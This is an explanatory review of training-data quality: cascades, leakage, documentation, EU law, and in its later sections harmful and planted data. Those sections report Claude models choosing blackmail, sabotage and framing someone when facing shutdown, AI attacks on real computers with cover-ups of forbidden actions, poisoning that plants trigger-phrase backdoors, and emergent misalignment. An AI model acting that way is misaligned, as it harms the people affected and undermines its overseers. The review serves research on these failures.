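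*FairGen* (2026) had more success by adding synthetic skin photographs, brain scans and chest X-rays to the training data to represent groups more fairly. The gaps between groups narrowed mainly because the weaker group improved. In one comparison, the AUC for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74. A generator can vary a patient's group without also changing the hospital, which may explain why this worked better than borrowing records. However, the two studies covered different tasks, and nobody has compared the methods directly.

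Hooker's objection applies to both approaches. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises it, a team that wants to repair its data must know in advance which characteristic matters and have reliable labels for it throughout the dataset. The X-ray researchers could balance the pneumonia rates because they knew which hospital each image came from. Many datasets do not record skin type or income, so teams using them cannot balance those characteristics.

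*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that a group's share of the training data has no simple relation to the model's performance for that group. Sometimes the disease is harder to see in one group's images. More images of the same kind may then add little, and changing the training method can equalise the results only by making them worse for everyone else. The remedy may be to go back to the clinic and collect a different measurement, such as another type of scan.

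## How dataset work is organised and how its faults spread

A team can return to the clinic for a better measurement only if it finds the fault while it still has the money and contacts to do so. Many teams find it too late. Sambasivan and colleagues, whose interviews supplied the example of the spotless eye images, call it a data cascade when an early data fault causes growing trouble later in a project.

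### Four causes of data cascades

The interviews took place between May and July 2020. Of the 53 interviewees, 23 worked mainly in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda. Forty-nine of them (92%) described at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) described two or more in a single project. The researchers sorted the cascades by cause, and one person could report several:

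| Cause | Everyone (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy or changing physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of use | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Physical conditions caused trouble because teams often collected training data in controlled settings and then used the model outdoors or in busy clinics. In an Indian road-safety project, the slightest camera movement could stop the system from detecting traffic violations. An American model that compared images from before and after a landslide mistook new houses and roads for landslides. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after launch.

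Rewards conflict when the people who collect the data gain nothing from doing it well. In one Indian health project, doctors cut tests short, and 25% to 30% of the recordings lasted less than ten minutes, too short to be useful. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data because of poor documentation, after collaborators changed the format without understanding what the data were for.

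The regional differences are based on small numbers of interviewees. Conflicting rewards affected eight of the 14 in Africa and two of the 16 in the United States. The gap does have a plausible explanation, since American teams mostly started from existing sources such as satellite images, while most teams in Africa and India had to collect their own data with the help of nurses, farmers or rangers who already had other jobs.

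The 92% figure, like the study's other percentages, is based on what people reported about their own projects, and it is not a failure rate for AI projects. The researchers found participants through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, and all the interviewees worked in fields where mistakes can hurt people. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching any team at work, and the study had no comparison group. Its questions were mostly about data, and similar questions about faulty model recipes might have produced a high percentage too.

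### From missing records to misplaced patrols

One interviewee in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike next, so that rangers could patrol there. The team trained it on past attacks and put it into use, but the rangers reported that the predicted locations were wrong. The team and the rangers investigated together and found that the data was missing most of the attacks.

Suppose poachers made 400 attacks and the records contain 100 of them, all in one part of the forest. The team holds back some of the recorded attacks as a test set, and the model finds 90% of those. If the other 300 attacks happened elsewhere, the model would find only 90 of the 400, or 22.5%. The team can't see this from the test because the test set has the same gap as the training set.

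A bad test score doesn't show whether the data is at fault, because it measures the whole system. Many interviewees responded to poor performance by adjusting hyperparameters. In wildlife projects, developers realised only afterwards that they needed to know where the water sources were, which land was farmland, and whether a person in the area was a villager, a ranger or a poacher.

The rangers were already short of resources, so sending them to the wrong places could leave other areas open to poachers. It could also make the next dataset worse. If rangers patrol mainly where the model predicts poaching, they will record attacks mostly in those places, and the new records will seem to confirm the old predictions.

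### Why data work gets little credit

The study takes its title from a health-care developer in India, who said that everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work. Most interviewees knew that data mattered, but new models lead to publications, citations and jobs, while an improved dataset is hard to show to an employer. Clients expected high performance and asked little about how a team had achieved it. Some developers tuned their models to look good in client demonstrations.

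These incentives affect people building products as well as the researchers whose papers Ng counted. The interviewees were developing particular products, as the steel plant was, and still had reasons to neglect the data.

Pay is a separate problem for the people who collect the data. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of performance, and lost the motivation to continue after collecting good data brought no rise in pay. Managers at partner organisations could gain joint publications and media attention, but these did little for frontline staff. In a few projects, field workers who received no extra pay, or a fee for each task, made data up. Paying more does not fully solve the problem, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind.

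Machine-learning education also focuses more on models than on data. Courses use small, clean datasets that somebody else has prepared, but 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch. An American professor said that computer scientists never learn to think about data collection. Teaching data collectors can also help. One Indian health-care researcher gave field partners a live display of data quality and reported that quality rose, although the study gives no figures for the change.

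### Data leakage

Researchers can also spoil a good dataset by the way they use it. Data leakage happens when a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use, so that its test score is too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
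| No test set | Scoring a model on the examples it trained on |
| Joint preparation of training and test data | Copying rare examples before splitting the data, so that copies end up on both sides |
| Choosing inputs with the help of the test data | Keeping the measurements that best predict the labels in the whole dataset |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Predicting high blood pressure from a patient's use of drugs for it |
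| Mixed-up dates | Training on records from after the test period |
| Related examples | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

Choosing a model's inputs before setting aside the test data can produce a good test score even when none of the inputs has any predictive value. Suppose a plant has photographs of 100 sheets, half of which are defective, and 1,000 measurements of each photograph that are as unrelated to defects as coin tosses. A typical measurement will match the labels 50 times, but the best of the 1,000 will match them about 66 times by luck. If the engineers choose that measurement first and then set aside 50 photographs for testing, a program that relies on it will score about 66% on the test but only 50% on new sheets.

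Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study is about predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. One had filled in missing values using the training and test records together, two had reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

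In this case, better handling of the data removed an apparent improvement that earlier researchers had credited to a better model recipe. Leakage can therefore distort the comparison between gains from better data and gains from better models, which data-centric machine learning depends on, so reported gains of either kind should be checked for leakage.

The 2023 study collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which had found leakage in 294 papers. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a later Princeton University list by the same researchers, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't give a general rate, since one review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers on law and another in only 18 of 122 on brain imaging. Most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed cases. On the other hand, Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage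 broadly enough to include sampling bias, as in the pneumonia models that failed at other hospitals.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about possible leakage. They say the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, while reading the papers alone would not. Researchers can still give false answers, and outsiders can verify the answers only if they have the code and data.

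### When data turns into behaviour

Six years after the cascade interviews, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson interviewed 16 people at nine organisations for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026). Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. The rest worked in telecommunications, industrial automation, data services or the development of large general-purpose models. Several of the organisations had mature data practices, yet faults still spread from one stage to the next.

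Driving software used to consist of separate programs for recognising objects, planning a route and controlling the car, and engineers could check what passed between them. Newer systems use a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. If the car does the wrong thing, the cause could be the images, the training data or something inside the network. One interviewee called this a "pixel to torque" problem. Engineers have to find the cause by running experiments, such as comparing different versions of the model. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data had given a driving model a directional bias.

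Faults in datasets spread partly because nobody is responsible for the whole pipeline. Separate teams look after the data sources, the models and the checks, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

Crash data has a gap in coverage because the most severe crashes destroy the hardware that records them. A team can study 10,000 crashes and still, by one interviewee's estimate, lack the 10% that account for 95% of fatal accidents. As with the poaching records, the most important cases are missing, but better-paid or better-trained collectors would not help here. The team would need another source, because the car cannot supply the data.

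Many teams now use models to evaluate data. In one automotive project, simple rules could not tell whether a lane marking was in the right place in laser-scanner data, and people could not look at every marking. An engineer trained a first model on the labeled data, ran it on the whole dataset, and sent sequences with unusually high loss back for relabeling. This finds far more errors than people could, but the model is trained on the same kind of labels it is used to check. If all the annotators make the same mistake, the model learns it and the loss on those labels is low, just as confident learning fails on the oily scratches.

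The problem gets worse when a model also generates the data. One interviewee pointed out that synthetic examples made from a few real ones cluster around them and leave the boundaries between classes uncovered, so the dataset grows without becoming more informative. Another trusted synthetic depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the simulator provided every distance exactly. Whether generated data is good enough depends on its use, and some teams set different standards for training and validation.

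AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, store notes for later use, and few organisations manage this data. One interviewee described a coding agent that gave strange answers after its memory became corrupted, and recovered when the user cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Inspecting the training set would not have revealed this fault. Only three interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

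For developers of large general-purpose models, the right to use a text has become a condition for training on it. One said that the team accepts only material with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, but also described it as impossible to know what is legal at this scale. (Public datasets can even contain illegal images, which the next section covers.)

People in the European Union can also demand that a company delete their personal data. One interviewee used a fitted line to explain why this is hard for a trained model. If people aged 30, 40 and 50 pay 300, 400 and 500 euros for insurance, a line fitted to their data still predicts 400 for a 40-year-old after the company deletes that person's record and fits the line again. The interviewee imagined a court asking why the system can still predict deleted data, and argued for methods that prove a deleted record no longer influences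 a model. But the new line's prediction comes entirely from the other two people, so a correct prediction is poor evidence that a record still influences the model. Any proof of deletion would have to examine the training process.

Gopinath and colleagues also had a small sample, recruited partly through referrals, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. Because the two sets of interviews cover different industries and countries, they can't show whether data practice improved between 2020 and 2026. The later interviews do point to a cause other than neglected data work, since a defect becomes harder and more costly to trace once a model has been trained on it.

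### Documentation, versions and experts

The best-known remedy is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. This document accompanies a dataset and describes its contents, how it was collected and its intended use. Data statements, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, do the same for language datasets and also describe the speakers and annotators. Provenance records list where each part of a dataset came from and what has happened to it since. With versioning, a team saves every state of the dataset so it can see which change caused a problem and restore an earlier version.

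These tools help with different faults. Versioning might have limited the loss of the medical robotics data, because the team could have seen when the format changed. Good notes saved a dataset collected on a rare expedition in Nordic waters. The American team had recorded even the time of a lunch break, which later helped explain a fault in the data.

Documentation would have helped the poaching model less, because the developers did not know that most attacks were missing from the data and so could not have noted it in a datasheet. The rangers knew enough to see that the predictions were wrong, and they might have spotted the gap if the team had shown them a map of the recorded attacks before training. But checks with experts are expensive, which is one reason teams often call in specialists only after a model has failed.

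Audits show that documentation is common for popular datasets but poor for others. In 2024, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined the descriptions of 7,433 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on what to consider before using the data had the least text. Also in 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong licence for others.

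There is little evidence that these practices lead to better models. In the 2020 interviews, the teams with the fewest cascades kept clear documentation, ran their models often, worked closely with experts and monitored new data as it arrived. Because they did all these things together, and may also have had more money or easier projects, the interviews don't show how much the documentation helped. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving some teams a well-documented dataset and others the same dataset without the documents, then comparing the models they build. A datasheet doesn't change the training data, so it can improve a model only if somebody reads it and then does something differently.

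### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Besides meeting the standards of relevance, representativeness and accuracy that Jung and colleagues cite, developers must manage how they design, collect, label and clean their data. They must record where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. They must also look for biases and gaps and work out how to deal with them.

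The law requires developers, among other things, to state what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". This would have raised the question of whether the developers of the American health programme should have used costs to stand for illness, though a developer could still answer such a question badly. The law also leaves much to judgement, such as how representative a dataset has to be.

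None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
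| Safety parts of regulated products, and some products themselves, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The steel plant's model would probably never be covered, because under the amended law a system used only for quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

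The same law helps teams check for unequal errors, which they cannot do without knowing which group people belong to. A new Article 4a lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

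Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a different duty. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the Commission released in July 2025. According to *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty began on 2 August 2025. The EU's AI Office could enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

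At first, few companies complied. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that when enforcement began in August, the same project had found 39 and believed that 20 were missing. The project gave most of the 39 a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. A later count in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one, so 37% were missing, compared with 34% in August.

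Some of the vagueness comes from the template. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique by the advocacy group Open Future, objects that the template lets developers give broad ranges instead of exact figures for a dataset's size and composition. These ranges may show what kinds of material a company used, but an outside researcher could not use them to rebuild the dataset or test whether better data explains the model's performance. The AI Office is investigating whether companies have met even this standard, according to a press report that the AI Accountability Lab cites.

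## Harmful and planted material in training sets

Material that makes up a tiny share of a dataset can harm the people it depicts, teach a model dangerous facts or plant a hidden behaviour in it. If a thousand of a dataset's six billion images were illegal, neither the public summaries that European law requires nor the model's average test score would reveal it.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion captioned images from Common Crawl. The dataset contains links rather than the images themselves (LAION, 2023), so anyone who trains on it has to download them. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

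In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel mainly searched with hashes, short fingerprints calculated from an image. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a program can find matches without anyone looking at the pictures. Some hashes match only an identical file, while others also match a resized copy. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to the matches, then had outside organisations check the new candidates.

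The search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the images came from many sources, including mainstream social media and adult video sites.

The 1,008 confirmed images amount to about one in every 5.8 million in the dataset. Relabelling a random sample is a good way to find systematic label errors, but it would probably have missed these images. Even a sample of a million would have had only a 16% chance of including any of them.

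Fortune (2023) reported that, before the report, researchers had thought image generators produced abuse images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. Thiel showed that real abuse images were in the training data too, but not how much they contributed to what the generators could produce. Measuring that in a controlled experiment would require training a model on illegal images. The real images harm the children in them regardless of how much they contributed. Generated images cause further harm because they can make victims harder to identify, as the child-safety group Thorn explains in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*.

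LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the report from journalists only a day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or even months. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) describes how it compared hashes of its images with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list. It had calculated its own hashes a year and a half earlier to detect whether anyone had swapped the image behind a link. After the comparison, it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had confirmed.

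LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer worked. The bound applies only to images that the organisations had already catalogued, since new abuse images are not on any list. As a further precaution, LAION removed images that a classifier had scored as almost certainly unsafe and that its keyword filters had also flagged as suspicious. This removed 65 million images, or about 29,000 for every known match. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million images, including most of the sexual content. If generators can combine pornography with photographs of children, the stricter version is probably the better safeguard, because removing only the known abuse images leaves both pornography and photographs of children in the data.

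LAION concluded that classifiers alone are not reliable enough, and it recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web also use hash lists. But cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new version of the dataset and called for the withdrawal of "tainted models". That August, the company Runway removed from Hugging Face an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained code, and it could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

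### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot correct their mistakes after release. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is safer to leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, using biology that could help someone make a biological weapon as the test case.

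Deep Ignorance tested a filter for sensitive biology on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the DCLM dataset. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and a program then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strict filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last 50 billion tokens of training and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed at this stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models had to repeat a little text.

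The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to dangerous knowledge. A program that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not decline overall.

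The knowledge was also hard to put back into the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps, and the filter's effect lasted more than ten times as long as that of the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not weaken the filter's effect.

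A determined attacker could run far more than 10,000 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering's main weakness is that it removes facts but not the ability to use them. When the researchers gave the filtered models the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods worked better together, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks, since someone who can already find the right paper gains less from a model that reads it.

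The team also added false biology to the training data, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores. The experiments covered only one model size, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains.

### Removing a skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used the same idea on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the ability to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the model and kept the general programming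 material.

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

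The cuts raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but it still kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3.

Filtering probably worked less well here than in biology because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can follow what a program does can often find its flaws, even if it has never read a text on hacking. Facts about a particular virus, by contrast, appear in few documents and are hard to work out from other knowledge. The two projects also filtered at different stages. Moonshot removed material only from the training that followed pretraining, so its result doesn't show what filtering from the start would have achieved.

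Moonshot said it wanted only to keep an open model from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it argued that open models also help people who defend software. The cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, which put it below DeepSeek's open model instead of above it. By Moonshot's standard that made a difference, though anyone can now download a model that solves four-fifths of the tasks.

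### Planted documents

LAION did not intend to include abuse images, and Moonshot did not intend to teach hacking. In data poisoning, someone deliberately puts harmful text on the web, hoping that developers will collect it and that it will change how their models behave.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of planted documents needed to create a hidden behaviour hardly changed as models and their training sets grew. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so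 the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Anthropic says that planted documents making up 0.00016% of the training tokens were enough for the largest model.

In a large dataset, correct labels outweigh random errors, but they probably don't protect against planted examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour. The behaviour appears only when a prompt contains an unusual phrase. Ordinary text contains almost no examples of how to continue after that phrase, so adding more of it doesn't counter the planted ones.

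The behaviour in these experiments was low-stakes, as the model only produced nonsense. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier studies had found harder to plant. An attacker also has to get the documents into a developer's dataset, and the behaviour has to survive later training. Defenders have the advantage of inspecting the dataset and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

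In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that the model acts against its developers' intentions.

### Narrow examples that change general conduct

A small fine-tuning set can change how a model behaves in situations that the examples don't cover. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained insecure code and did not warn the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that AI should rule over people or gave dangerous advice. On a chosen set of questions it gave such responses about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

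The flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment. A second dataset contained the same answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and a model trained on it did not become misaligned. This is probably because the first dataset taught the model to act as an assistant that deceives its users, while the second showed an assistant doing what its users asked. A team that checked only the code would have given both datasets the same quality score.

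The same kind of spread can be useful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, a model acting as an agent learned that its company was about to shut it down and that it had compromising information about the engineer responsible.

The researchers mainly blame a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. They think that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about hostile AI. Claude misbehaved more often when the test gave it a different name, which fits this explanation.

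They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma acts properly | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
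| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| A person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice set worked as well as one 28 times its size, though its examples were much less like the test. It also gave the best result on a broader automated check of the model's conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without improving conduct on other checks. That outcome is worse for safety because the problem remains and developers have lost a warning sign of it.

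The improvement depended on rewriting the answers as well as on the subject of the examples. A model first drafted the advice, then rewrote each answer to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour fell only to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 itself wrote this material, so the improvement did not come from a stronger teacher.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

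These experiments used older Claude models and a few kinds of test. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a model that passes every test would still do harm in some situations. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and serious misbehaviour has continued. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

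The two accounts can both be right, because the effect of the advice data carried over to a few tests unlike it, while Lindsey was describing the company's experience with alignment training in general. Lindsey's judgement is broader and more recent, so it is the better guide to what a developer should expect from a new dataset. These results and those from the insecure code suggest that developers cannot yet predict how far the effect of a set of examples will spread, so they have to test the model in situations the data did not cover.

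### Which text can stay unfiltered

Mohri and colleagues base their case for unfiltered text on loss and a few question-answering benchmarks, which would not reveal any of the harms above. A model that has learned dangerous biology predicts text on the subject better, so some of the information that lowers the loss is what a safety filter is meant to remove.

In practice the conflict is smaller than it sounds, because quality filters discard much more text than safety filters do. The RefinedWeb rules remove 87% of web text, while the strict biology filter removed 8.4% of documents, many of them harmless. If those documents were of average length and the data term of the loss shrinks as 1/D^0.3, losing them raises that term by 2.7%. A developer with enough compute could therefore stop filtering for quality, continue filtering for safety and keep most of the benefit of the extra text. Removing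 known abuse images is legally required and would not measurably harm the model.

Safety filters may work less well on raw web pages. O'Brien and colleagues applied theirs to DCLM, a mostly English dataset. Raw web text also includes Russian and Chinese pages, where a list of English terms would miss the same biology content.

Planted documents are a stronger reason for caution than occasional false statements. Correct pages can outweigh an occasional false statement, but no other page can counteract a planted document about a phrase that nobody else uses. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset doesn't dilute the planted document's effect. A strict quality filter isn't a dependable defence either, because it removes planted pages only if they resemble the junk it was built to reject.

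There is a better case for keeping abusive language in training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for keeping a model from acquiring knowledge found in only a small number of documents, but much less well for preventing tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. This would explain why their filter worked, while models trained on some toxic text were easier to make polite. It is still a hypothesis based on a few studies of fairly small models. Anthropic's results are consistent with it, since the company improved Claude's conduct by adding better stories about AI without removing the old science fiction.

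How strictly to filter also depends on how the developer will release the model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and watch for misuse. It could also train the model without dangerous knowledge and supply the relevant documents only to trusted users, an option O'Brien and colleagues raise. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can try to extract whatever the model learned.
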